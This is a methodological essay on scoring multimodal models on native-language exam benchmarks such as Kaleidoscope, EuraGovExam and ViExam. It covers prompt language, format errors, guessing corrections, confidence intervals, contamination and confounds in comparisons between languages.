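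The most useful test is to give the strongest available model the questions without their pictures. The team should run each question several times with the options in a different order, because a model guessing among four options has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right three times in a row. Questions that the model keeps getting right probably don't need their pictures. Someone who knows the subject should then try those questions without the pictures, since the model may remember them from its training data.

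It is better to label these questions "useful" and report separate scores for the two groups than to delete them, because the real exam also includes pictures that candidates don't strictly need. The score on the questions with essential pictures measures how well a model uses pictures, and the score on all the questions can still be compared with real candidates' results.

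## Running the models and scoring the answers

A model's score on the same exam questions can change with the instructions, how much the model may write before answering, how a program finds the answer in the reply, and image size. The published exam benchmarks handle these choices differently.

### The language of the instructions

The model receives each question with an instruction that explains the task and the form of the answer. Kim and colleagues gave every model on EuraGovExam the same English instruction, whatever the language of the exam. Dang and colleagues wrote their main instruction for ViExam in Vietnamese, and scores changed when they switched to English.

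Instructions in the language of the exam are closest to real use, because a Vietnamese pupil would normally write to a model in Vietnamese. But someone has to translate them, and a clumsy translation can make a model answer in the wrong format in that language only. A native speaker can check a one-sentence instruction in a few minutes. Using the same English instruction for every exam avoids translation errors, but each request then mixes two languages.

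For Kaleidoscope, Salazar and colleagues translated the instructions into every language tested for the three closed models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o), which run only on their developers' servers. They gave the eight open models instructions only in English.

### Step-by-step or direct answers

Salazar and colleagues also told the closed models to think step by step before answering, while the open models had to give only their choice. Writing out the steps usually helps with questions that need a calculation, but the team dropped it for the open models because the smaller ones often failed to give the answer in the required format. The table shows four of the six open models they tested both ways. Total accuracy counts a format error as a wrong answer, and valid accuracy excludes it.

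| Model | Step by step: total accuracy | Format errors | Valid accuracy | Direct: total accuracy | Format errors | Valid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision 32B | 38.9% | 8.0% | 42.1% | 39.3% | 1.1% | 39.7% |
| Aya-Vision 8B | 33.1% | 6.2% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.2% | 6.3% | 37.6% | 39.6% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.9% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.2% | 35.6% |

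The two Qwen models did better with direct answers on every measure. The result for Aya-Vision 32B is less clear, because it did better step by step on the questions where its answer was readable. If it had guessed on the others, its expected score would be about 41.0% step by step and 39.5% with direct answers, so its problem was probably the answer format more than the reasoning. Because the direct instruction was in English, the test changed both the language of the instruction and the way of answering, and it can't show which change helped the Qwen models.

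Kaleidoscope's comparison between closed and open models therefore reflects both the quality of the models and the way the team questioned them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.9% on all questions, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the best open model, scored 52.9%. Some of that gap may exist because Salazar and colleagues report only direct answers from the Qwen model, which is large enough that it might have gained from reasoning. The different treatment probably also lowered the closed models' scores, since GPT-4o gave no readable answer to 10.5% of the image questions, compared with 0.03% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Comparisons within the closed group or within the open group don't have this problem.

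Running every model with both instructions and publishing both scores would be fairer. If the budget allows only one run, a team can choose the better instruction for each model on a few hundred separate questions and report which one it used.

Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so the instruction to reason matters less and the amount of reasoning matters more. *Overview of ImageCLEF 2025* (Dimitrov, Hee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in the shared task found that a larger reasoning allowance raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score, but that too much could hurt on biology and chemistry questions with graphics. In Dang and colleagues' tests on ViExam, OpenAI's o3 scored 74.1% at its default "medium" effort, while three models that they class as non-thinking scored 48% to 60%. Published scores should therefore be reported with the effort setting and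 the limit on reply length.

Another setting, temperature, controls how random the model's word choices are. Salazar and colleagues used 0.7, so a second run would give somewhat different answers. For every model except o3, Dang and colleagues set it to 0, which makes replies nearly repeatable.

### Finding the answer in the reply

A program has to find the chosen option in each reply. In Kaleidoscope, closed models put the letter between two fixed tags, and open models put it in a labelled data field. Dang and colleagues asked for the letter in curly brackets. Kim and colleagues told models to end with "The answer is" and a letter from A to E. Their program counted anything else as wrong, including a reply with two answers.

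These rules can fail when an exam uses other labels. Ukrainian papers usually label the options А, Б, В and Г. The third looks like a Latin B but has a different character code, so a program may reject it. Converting it to a Latin B would record the third option as the second. Japanese civil-service papers usually number their options, so a rule that accepts only letters would reject an answer in which the model copied the number from the page.

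The scoring program should accept the answer labels that the exam uses and convert them by position. Before trusting it, a team should have a native speaker read about 100 replies per language and compare the answers they identify with the program's output.

### Image size

Salazar and colleagues set images to 512 by 512 pixels, but they state this in a note on the open models, so the closed models may have received larger images. Dang and colleagues converted exam pages at 300 dots per inch, which makes an A4 page about 2,480 pixels wide. Shrinking a page-wide figure from that width to 512 pixels would reduce a ten-point letter from about 42 pixels to 9. Plain Latin letters may still be legible at that size, but Bengali or Telugu letters with small marks above and below probably won't be. The image size could partly explain low scores on diagrams in these languages.

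Kim and colleagues kept the original resolution and shrank an image only if it exceeded a model's limit, without changing its proportions. This is the better rule, and it is essential for image-only questions. It costs more because most services charge more for larger images. The limits also differ between models, so two models may not receive exactly the same image. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, the Japanese school-test dataset, caps each image at 7 megabytes for every provider.

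### When a model gives no usable answer

Format errors can change a ranking completely, as the results for Kaleidoscope's 814 English image questions show.

| Model | Total accuracy | Format errors | Valid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.7% | 0.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% | 33.9% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.9% | 41.6% | 63.2% |

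Claude is 26 points behind Gemini and 17 behind Qwen in total accuracy, but level with Gemini and nine points ahead of Qwen in valid accuracy. Valid accuracy is total accuracy divided by the share of replies that were readable. Claude's total accuracy was 36.9% and 41.6% of its replies were unreadable, so its valid accuracy is 36.9 / (1 − 0.416) = 63.2%.

Salazar and colleagues attribute the English errors mainly to the models refusing health and medical questions because of company policies. Their figures by subject don't support this for Claude, which had 22.4% format errors in engineering and only 1.2% in medicine. These figures cover all languages, but about 340 of Claude's roughly 370 format errors on image questions were in English, so the figures mostly reflect errors in English. GPT-4o had many errors in medicine (14.6%), but more in engineering (18.9%) and history (18.1%).

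Long engineering calculations may have exceeded the 1,024-token limit, if that limit applied to the closed models. But Claude's error rate in mathematics, where answers can also be long, was only 1.5%. I think a peculiarity of one English exam is more likely than either explanation, and reading a few dozen of the replies would probably show the cause.

A pupil gets nothing from a refusal, so total accuracy is the better guide to how useful a model is, but it understates what a model can do. If Claude had guessed on the questions it left unanswered, its expected English score would have been 36.9 + 41.6 / 4, or 47.3%. Using valid accuracy to judge ability assumes that a model would have done as well on the questions it left unanswered as on the rest, which can overstate its ability if it declined the hardest ones. Each model's valid accuracy also covers a different set of questions, so a fair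 comparison should use only the questions that all the models answered.

An average over languages can hide a high format-error rate in one of them. Kaleidoscope's main results are macro-averages, in which each of the 18 languages counts equally. Claude's format-error rate on image questions is 41.6% in English, but this adds only 2.3 points to its average rate of 3.2%.

Kim and colleagues don't report format errors for EuraGovExam, and some of their results are hard to interpret without them. GPT-5.2 scored 69.9%, well below the older GPT-5 (85.8%), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.5%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro (87.0%). The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse at exams. GPT-5.2's score was between 78% and 84% of GPT-5's in each of the five regions, as one would expect if about a fifth of its replies were unreadable regardless of the exam. The cause could be the fixed limit on reply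 length, since a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before writing its final line.

Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, scored over 95% on the Taiwanese questions and about 30% on the Japanese ones. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that Japanese documents remain hard for models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6% on the same Japanese questions. Gemini 3 Pro may instead have lost marks for answering Japanese questions with numbers, since Taiwanese exam papers usually label their options with letters. The released outputs would be enough to check both explanations.

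Format errors probably also explain the below-chance scores on EuraGovExam, such as LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 7.2%. Four of the ten wrong answers that Kim and colleagues examined closely contained no valid choice, including one from Claude Sonnet 4.

A team can reduce the problem by asking again when a reply has no readable answer. In tests on the Japanese dataset, GPT-5 sometimes returned an empty reply, so the researchers added a line to its instruction that forbade blank answers. Only GPT-5 received this line, so its conditions differed slightly from those of the other models. It would be fairer to apply the same rule to every model, such as one retry with a stricter instruction, and to publish the error rate before and after. Refusals, replies that hit the length limit and replies in the wrong form should also be counted separately, because a developer would fix each differently.

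### Allowing for guesses and small samples

The usual correction for guessing uses the chance level:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

with both figures as fractions. The result is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87.0% on EuraGovExam, where the chance level is 23.7%, becomes (0.870 − 0.237) / 0.763, or 83%. The correction matters most when tests have different numbers of options. An accuracy of 50% becomes 25% if there are three options and 37.5% if there are five.

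The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. If a model can rule out two wrong options, the formula overestimates how many answers it knows. A negative result usually has a cause other than lack of knowledge. Aya-Vision 8B had a total accuracy of 11.1% on Kaleidoscope's Telugu questions, which the formula converts to −18.5%. Its score was this low because 56.8% of its replies were unreadable.

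Small samples need a confidence interval as well, which is a range of true accuracies that would fit the observed score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 35 of Kaleidoscope's 126 Nepali questions correctly, or 27.8%, the highest score of the ten models with published Nepali results. Kim and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. With p for the accuracy, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

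(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Claude scored 27.8% on the 126 Nepali questions. The confidence interval is centered at 28.4% with a half-width of 7.7 percentage points, so it runs from about 21% to 36%. This range includes 25%, the score expected from random guessing, so Claude may have been guessing. After the correction for guessing, the interval runs from −6% to 15%, so Claude may have known the answers to anywhere from none of the questions to about one in seven.

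Even the best of the ten models did no better than chance on the Nepali questions, so the scores don't show which models are better. They also don't prove that the models can't read Nepali. All 126 questions are in one subject and need an image, so they may be hard in any language. A mismatched answer key would also push every model's score towards 25%, and a Nepali speaker with the official key could check for a mismatch in a day.

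The interval accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test, not for errors in the answer key or variation between runs at a temperature above 0.

### Wrong answers that favour option B

Models sometimes favor one answer letter when they guess. Dang and colleagues examined four models' wrong answers on a subset of ViExam in which A, B, C and D were correct equally often. Without any bias, each letter should account for about 25% of the wrong answers. B accounted for 31.1%, compared with 23.6% for A, 23.4% for C and 21.9% for D.

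The bias toward B differs between models. GPT-4.1 chose B in 36.0% of its wrong answers, o3 in 33.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 26.8%. Dang and colleagues call the bias significant for all four models, but Gemini's figure is probably within the range of chance. The subset can contain at most about 900 wrong answers from Gemini, which gives a margin of error of about three points. Dang and colleagues suggest that B is the right answer unusually often in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

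A model's bias toward one answer letter affects its score if the answer key is uneven. If B is correct for 30% of an exam's four-option questions, a model that always picks B when unsure gets 30% of those questions right instead of 25%. A team can remove the effect by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. This is easy if the options are text, but in the image-only format somebody has to edit the picture. A simpler check is to count how often each letter is correct in the key and how often each model chooses it.

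### Comparing models with people

Dang and colleagues compare the models with Vietnamese pupils, who averaged 66.5% in the national graduation exam. The pupils' average covers only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography, while the models' averages also include the driving and IQ questions. The table compares pupils and models on the five shared subjects.

| | Pupils | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
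|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 85.1% | 48.5% |
| Physics | 66.7% | 69.0% | 37.1% |
| Chemistry | 66.8% | 82.8% | 68.5% |
| Biology | 62.8% | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| Geography | 71.9% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Average of the five | 66.5% | 78.6% | 60.1% |
| Average of all seven | none | 74.1% | 59.9% |

On the shared subjects, o3 led the pupils by 12.1 points instead of 7.5. It beat their average in every subject, though only by 2.3 points in physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still below the pupils overall, but well ahead of them in geography.

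The pupils' averages also include text-only questions, on which models do better. In Dang and colleagues' 210 matched pairs of questions, the four closed models averaged 61.2% on the picture questions and 70.6% on the text-only ones, while o3 scored 77.6% and 87.6%. On whole exam papers, the models would probably have done better against the pupils than ViExam suggests. Nobody knows by how much, because there are no separate figures for the pupils on picture questions.

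The Japanese dataset avoids both problems. It consists of all 44 science, mathematics and Japanese questions from Japan's 2022 National Assessment of Academic Ability for pupils in their last year of middle school. The government gives this test to the whole year group, and the average scores come from 928,509 pupils. Models and pupils can be compared on the same questions.

The official reports also group the pupils' answers by type. In one question, pupils had to explain why the sum of two even numbers that differ by four is always divisible by four. The sum is 2n + (2n + 4), or 4(n + 1). Twenty per cent of pupils gave the full explanation in this form, 3.9% wrote four times some other expression, and 19.6% left the answer blank. These figures would matter to a teacher who wants to use a model to predict or explain pupils' errors.

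Twenty-four of the 44 questions are open-ended, and two of the researchers, one of them a former schoolteacher, marked the models' answers. The table gives the marks for three models.

| Open-ended questions | Pupils | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (10) | 57.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Mathematics (10) | 53.1% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Japanese (4) | 71.2% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |

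The models did badly in Japanese partly because they failed a question that asks pupils to write a given word in kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. Four questions are only weak evidence, though, and even in science one question is worth ten points.

The open-ended questions also show that automatic marking can be unreliable. GPT-4o, used as a marker, gave GPT-5 50% in science, where the two human markers gave it 75%, and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% in mathematics, where they gave it 55%. The team also measured how many characters each answer shares with the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 out of 1 on this measure in mathematics, although the two human markers judged 90% of its answers correct. Correct explanations lose marks under this method if they are worded differently, so open-ended exam questions still need human markers, or at least a human check of the automatic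 marks.

The dataset is also limited as a way to compare models with people. Pupils saw the original exam pages, while the models got a simplified version with the text in reading order and the pictures as separate files. The models also had to answer without showing their working. These two changes affect the difficulty of the questions in opposite directions.

### Past papers in the training data

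Nine models averaged 72.8% on the 20 Japanese multiple-choice questions with the pictures and 66.7% without any pictures. The published averages imply that pupils, who had the pictures, got about 50% of the same questions right. The models may have worked out the answers from the text, but they may also have seen the questions before, because the government published them with their answers in 2022.

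Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a particular risk for native exams. Authorities publish past papers and keys so that candidates can practise, and other websites copy them. Many of the files that Dang and colleagues downloaded for ViExam had answer keys or worked solutions at the end, which their program cut off. A company that collects training text from the same websites gets the questions, answers and explanations together. Showing the questions as images offers little protection, since a model that can read a question can also recognise it from training.

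The most direct defence against contamination is to test a model on an exam that candidates sat after the developer finished collecting its training data. The Japanese dataset paper proposes this for future years, since Japan sets a new test every year. A team can also compare scores on an old exam and a new one. Suppose a model scores 85% on the old exam and 75% on the new one, while the pupils' average falls from 66% to 64%. The new exam was slightly harder, which accounts for about two points of the model's drop. The other eight may come from contamination.

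This needs many questions. With 44 questions and a score near 75%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a single year of the Japanese test could not show a drop of that size. It also needs the exam year for every question and the date the training data ends, which developers don't always publish. The model must not have access to web search during the test.

Organisers can publish the questions, keep the answers private and mark the submissions themselves. ImageCLEF, a yearly series of research competitions, did this in 2025 with new questions added to EXAMS-V. Dimitrov and colleagues collected 3,565 questions in 13 languages. For several languages, they used newer editions of exams they had drawn on before. Teams got the questions as images and could submit several times before the deadline of 14 May 2025 (ImageCLEF, 2025), but they saw no scores until the end, and only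 the last submission counted. Without scores, a team can't adjust its system to the test by trial and error.

The answers were only partly secret, because Dimitrov and colleagues took them from exam papers that anyone could find online. After the competition, they published the answers with the questions. This lets other researchers use the test, but models trained since then may have had it in their training data. A high score from a newer model is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same score was in May 2025.

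ImageCLEF (2026) announced a new dataset of academic questions from 2025 for its next edition and required open-source systems. Using new questions every year makes it less likely that models saw the answers in training, but only if the models are tested soon after the questions are published. A model released in mid-2026 may already have 2025 exam papers in its training data.

Renewing the questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new set may be easier or harder. Organisers can deal with this by running the same two or three open models every year. The models' weights don't change, so if their scores fall, the questions have become harder.

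### High scores and newer models

The best published scores on most of these tests are now high.

| Test | Best score | Model or system |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscope | 62.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ImageCLEF 2025 | 81.4% | Several Gemini models in sequence |
| VMMU (the ViExam questions) | 86.3% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| EuraGovExam | 87.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. The Kaleidoscope figure is the most out of date. On ViExam's questions, the best score rose from 74.1% with o3 to 86.3% with Gemini 3 Pro within a year. The leaderboard on EuraGovExam's project page still has Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place, but its successors' low scores there probably result from the format problems described above.

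The ImageCLEF score comes from a chain of models: one described the image, another checked the description and a third answered the question. The second-placed team scored 59.9% across all languages. About 63% of the questions were text-only, so much of the score reflects reading and subject knowledge rather than the use of pictures.

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish them. The winning ImageCLEF system got 95.1% in Croatian, which is 193 of 203 questions. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, about six of the system's ten errors may be errors in the key. A better model could answer only a few more questions correctly, a gain well within the margin of error.

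Saturation matters less to a driving school that only needs to know whether a model would pass the theory test. Researchers comparing the best models need harder questions. They can report the hardest subjects separately, such as physics in ViExam, or add open-ended questions, as ImageCLEF did in 2026.

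## Comparing scores between languages

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 81% of Kaleidoscope's Lithuanian image questions correctly but 63% of the English ones, counting only readable answers. It was almost certainly trained on far more English than Lithuanian, so it is unlikely to understand Lithuanian better. English ranks seventh of the 18 languages on this measure, behind languages such as Ukrainian and Dutch. The scores come from different exams, so a model can score 30 points lower in one language than in another without being any worse at it.

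### Why native exams give such different scores

The mix of subjects probably matters most. On Kaleidoscope's image questions, Claude's valid accuracy was 93.4% in sociology, 83.7% in history and 81.5% in geography, but 58.7% in physics and 44.4% in mathematics. The Lithuanian questions come from college graduation exams with a large share of humanities and social sciences, and Salazar and colleagues suggest this may explain the high score. Claude scored 39.6% on the Serbian questions, which are all mathematics.

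These subject averages also depend on which languages the questions come from. If most of the history questions come from languages with easy exams, history will look easier than it is. To separate the effects of subject and language, we need languages that share several subjects, but eight of Kaleidoscope's 18 languages cover only one subject.

Exam level also differs. Kaleidoscope's exams range from high-school papers to professional licensing tests, and its English questions include the SAT, an American college admission test, and India's GATE engineering exam. Salazar and colleagues list uncontrolled difficulty as a limitation of Kaleidoscope.

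The share of image questions affects any score that combines both types. Claude's valid accuracy averaged 57.2% on image questions and 73.6% on text-only ones. At these averages, a language with equal numbers of each would score about 65%. Telugu and Nepali have only image questions, so they would score about 57%, eight points lower, even if the model handled every language equally well.

Comparing only image questions removes this difference, but the types of image still vary between languages. Claude scored 80.1% on maps and 50.5% on figures, which raises its score in languages with many geography questions.

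Small samples make some scores imprecise. Claude's Serbian score, based on 1,000 questions, has a margin of error of about three points either way, while its Croatian score, based on 162, has a margin of nearly eight.

### Kaleidoscope's results by language

The table gives Claude's valid accuracy on the image questions, with the resource class that Salazar and colleagues assign to each language.

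| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Resource class | Script | Subjects | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 83.8% | High | Latin | 11 | 1,000 |
| Lithuanian | 81.4% | Mid | Latin | 6 | 340 |
| Spanish | 77.7% | High | Latin | 6 | 741 |
| Ukrainian | 75.2% | Mid | Cyrillic | 8 | 1,000 |
| German | 73.7% | High | Latin | 1 | 361 |
| Dutch | 65.6% | High | Latin | 10 | 509 |
| English | 63.2% | High | Latin | 9 | 814 |
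| Hindi | 57.2% | High | Devanagari | 12 | 1,000 |
| Telugu | 56.0% | Low | Telugu | 1 | 1,000 |
| French | 51.7% | High | Latin | 1 | 381 |
| Arabic | 50.3% | High | Arabic | 10 | 191 |
| Bengali | 49.6% | Mid | Bengali | 6 | 400 |
| Croatian | 47.5% | High | Latin | 1 | 162 |
| Persian | 45.6% | High | Arabic | 5 | 1,000 |
| Russian | 45.4% | High | Cyrillic | 1 | 872 |
| Serbian | 39.6% | High | Cyrillic | 1 | 1,000 |
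| Hungarian | 38.9% | High | Latin | 1 | 560 |
| Nepali | 28.0% | Low | Devanagari | 1 | 126 |

Lithuanian had the highest overall scores in Kaleidoscope, but Portuguese is slightly ahead on the image questions alone.

**Resource classes.** Salazar and colleagues conclude that models do better in high-resource languages than in mid- and low-resource ones, but the averages for their own classes don't follow this order. The results below are for the four strongest models, with every language in a class counting equally.

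| Resource class | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (13 languages) | 56.9% | 55.7% | 54.2% | 47.4% |
| Mid (3 languages) | 68.7% | 66.0% | 73.3% | 61.3% |
| Low (2 languages) | 42.0% | 40.6% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

All four models did best in the mid-resource class, mainly because of Lithuanian and Ukrainian. The low-resource class comes last, but it contains only Telugu and Nepali. Claude did better in Telugu than in seven of the 13 high-resource languages, so the low average is largely due to Nepali, which has 126 questions. If every question in the class counted equally, Claude's average would be 52.9% instead of 42.0%.

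The expected order appears if we use the grouping in the preprint's text, which puts Persian, Serbian, Croatian and Hungarian with the low- and mid-resource languages. Claude then averages 63.2% in the nine high-resource languages and 51.3% in the other nine. The conclusion therefore depends on how these four languages are classified. Claude scored below 48% in all four, but three of them have only one subject each, so their low scores may have little to do with how much text exists in the language.

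Salazar and colleagues also found that models do better in languages with Latin script. By the grouping in their results table, Claude averaged 69.3% in Latin script and 51.2% in other scripts, a gap of 18.1 points. But the table lists Croatian, Hungarian and Lithuanian, which use the Latin alphabet, as non-Latin. Moving them to the Latin group changes the averages to 64.8% and 49.7% and narrows the gap to 15.2 points.

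Serbian's grouping also needs a check, because people write the language in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The published Serbian example is in Cyrillic. The table groups Serbian correctly if the other 999 questions are too, but the gap would shrink to 11.4 points if they were in Latin script.

The 15.2-point gap between the two groups of nine languages is also uncertain because scores vary so much within each group. If we treat the 18 languages as a sample from a larger set of languages, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 30 points.

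Dividing the languages by number of subjects gives an even larger gap. Claude averaged 65.0% in the ten languages with at least five subjects and 47.6% in the eight with only one. This doesn't explain the script gap, because languages in Latin script still score higher by 18.8 points among the ten and by 10.7 among the eight. Some of the remaining gap could come from the choice of subjects or the difficulty of the exams, and some could be a real effect of script.

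There is evidence that script alone can affect accuracy. *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on the same 1,000 questions with images in the three scripts used for Punjabi (Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Roman letters). The largest difference in accuracy between scripts was 16%, about as large as the whole Latin advantage in Kaleidoscope, though the typical difference was smaller.

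Researchers could easily run a similar test on Kaleidoscope, because it stores the wording of each question as text and a short program can convert Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters almost without error. Any difference between scores on the two versions would come from the script, since the language, subject and difficulty would stay the same. Labels inside the pictures would remain in the original script, so the test might understate the effect.

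Besides misplacing languages, the preprint mislabels four open models in an appendix table of results by subject. For example, the table gives Aya-Vision 8B 87.2% in sociology, while the main text gives that score to Qwen2.5-VL 72B and gives Aya-Vision 8B 57.7%. The main text is almost certainly right, because Aya-Vision 8B is one of the weakest models on every other measure.

The figures above come from the preprint, which Salazar and colleagues last revised on 29 April 2025. The study then appeared at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The conference abstract gives the same number of questions, languages and subjects, and the same conclusion that models perform poorly on low-resource languages. Anyone quoting results for single languages should compare them with the tables in the conference paper.

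### Regions and subjects in EuraGovExam

EuraGovExam, the collection of about 8,000 civil-service questions, seems better suited to comparing languages. All its questions come from one broad kind of exam, and every model received them as images with the same instruction. Kim and colleagues conclude from it that a question's region matters more than its subject.

The models' scores varied more between the five regions than between the 17 subjects. Averaged over the 28 models, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 160.5 between regions and 64.2 between subjects, a ratio of 2.5. This corresponds to a typical spread of about 12.7 percentage points between regions and 8.0 between subjects.

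The calculation treats region and subject as separate, but each region has its own mix of subjects and its own level of difficulty. Some of the variation between regions could therefore come from subjects, and vice versa. Kim and colleagues say that a two-way analysis of variance, which estimates the effects of region and subject together, partly accounts for this, but they give no figures from that analysis.

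The ratio also depends on a few unusual models. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, three of the 28 models, account for more than a third of the variance between regions. Without them, the ratio falls to a little over 2, so the general finding still holds.

For the strongest models, the variance between regions comes mostly from India. Gemini 2.5 Pro's variance was 81 between regions and 30 between subjects, a ratio of 2.7. Leaving India out reduces the variance between regions to 10. For GPT-5, it falls from 84 to 17, compared with 45 between subjects. The comparison is slightly unfair because the subject scores still include Indian questions, but the other four regions differ little for these two models. India also has most of the questions that every model missed, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

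In Kim and colleagues' results, average scores were highest for Taiwan (57%), followed by the EU (52%), South Korea (42%), India (38%) and Japan (35%). They describe this ranking as consistent across all the models, but the strongest ones don't follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini all scored 14 to 19 points higher on the Japanese questions than on the Indian ones.

The data include only one set of exams per region, so they can't show why a region is hard. Japan's exams differ from Taiwan's in language, script, page layout, difficulty and how answer options are labeled, so a gap in scores could come from any combination of these.

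### One model's collapse on Japanese questions

The largest differences between regions come from models that did surprisingly badly on the Japanese questions.

| Region | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro preview | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 95.5% | 94.8% | 96.1% | 73.3% |
| European Union | 88.1% | 83.9% | 89.0% | 54.4% |
| South Korea | 91.1% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 14.0% |
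| India | 69.2% | 68.4% | 66.5% | 13.0% |
| Japan | 87.6% | 87.5% | 31.3% | 7.1% |

Two tables in the EuraGovExam paper give slightly different scores for Gemini 3 Pro. One gives 97.5% for Taiwan and 29.6% for Japan, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to how the Japanese pages look. The pages mix Chinese characters with Japanese syllabic signs, and they can have vertical text and small pronunciation guides. Taiwanese exams also use Chinese characters, so they argue that knowing the characters isn't enough.

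This explanation is plausible for weaker models. For example, GPT-4o scored 26.0% on the Japanese questions and 66.7% on the Taiwanese ones. It is much less convincing for Gemini 3 Pro, because its predecessor did well on the same pages. The paper's detailed error analysis adds little evidence, because it covers only two wrong answers on Japanese questions, neither from Gemini 3 Pro, and classes only one of them as partly a reading error.

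Gemini 3 Pro may instead have chosen the right options but answered with the numbers printed on the Japanese papers, which the scoring program rejects. South Korean papers usually number their options too, and South Korea is the only other region where Gemini 3 Pro scored far below Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 17 points. In the three regions that generally use letters (Taiwan, India and the EU), the two models scored within three points of each other.

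The limit on reply length is a less likely cause, because it should also have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on long Taiwanese questions, but the model got 96% of the Taiwanese questions right.

These explanations are hypotheses, and the answer-label explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro better than the other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored only 13.0% on the Indian questions, which have lettered options, so labels can't be its only problem. Its 7.1% in Japan points to unreadable answers of some kind, because guessing among five options would score about 20% even without reading the page. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most about a third of its replies were readable.

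To test this, a researcher could take the released outputs, count the replies without a valid letter in each region, then mark them again, accepting "1" as A, "2" as B and so on. If Gemini 3 Pro's Japanese score rises to near 88%, the marking was at fault, and the researcher should also recalculate the variance between regions. If the score stays near 31% and most replies contain a valid letter, Kim and colleagues' explanation becomes much stronger.

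### Matching questions by subject and level

The simplest fair comparison uses only questions of the same subject and level in each language. Kaleidoscope partly allows this, since its French, Russian and Serbian questions are all mathematics, and the published examples in all three languages come from the international Mathematical Kangaroo contest.

| Image questions in mathematics | French (381) | Russian (872) | Serbian (1,000) |
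|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 45.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.2% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 46.4% | 39.3% | 35.9% |

All four models did best in French and worst in Serbian. Claude scored 12 points higher in French than in Serbian, with a margin of error of about six points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It is far smaller than the 42-point gap between Lithuanian and Serbian, and one would expect such a gap if models handle French better.

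But the Kangaroo has separate tests for different age groups, and the French set may contain more problems for younger children. *M3Kang*, the translated collection of 1,747 Kangaroo problems sorted by school grade, could help to check this. Someone could look up each Kaleidoscope problem there and compare the languages within each grade. It would be even better to compare individual problems that appear in all three languages.

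When two languages share several subjects in different proportions, an evaluator can calculate a score for each subject and then average these scores with the same weights in both languages. Suppose a model gets the following results:

| | History | Mathematics | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 136 of 160 (85%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 166 of 220 (75%) |
| Language B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 74 of 180 (41%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

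The raw scores are 30 points apart. If history and mathematics each count for half of the score, language A gets 67.5% and language B gets 60.6%, a gap of about seven points. The margin of error for this gap is about 12 points, mostly because language B has only 20 history questions and language A has 60 mathematics questions. So the model may be equally good in both languages.

This method assumes that "history" and "school-leaving level" mean about the same in both countries. Native teachers would have to judge that from a sample of the exam papers. The method also needs at least one shared subject. The German questions in Kaleidoscope come from an amateur radio exam and have no close match in most of the other languages.

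### Regression with subject and language terms

Matching throws away the questions without a counterpart. A regression can use all of them by estimating the effect of each factor at the same time. For questions with right or wrong answers, the usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + subject + level + image type + language

where p is the chance of a correct answer and each term is a number estimated from the data. The left side is called the log-odds. The language term then estimates how much harder questions in that language are after allowing for the other factors.

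A language term of −0.5, for example, would lower a model's chance on an easy question from 80% to 71% and on a harder one from 50% to 38%. Such a term is often more realistic than subtracting the same number of percentage points on every question, because the chance can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

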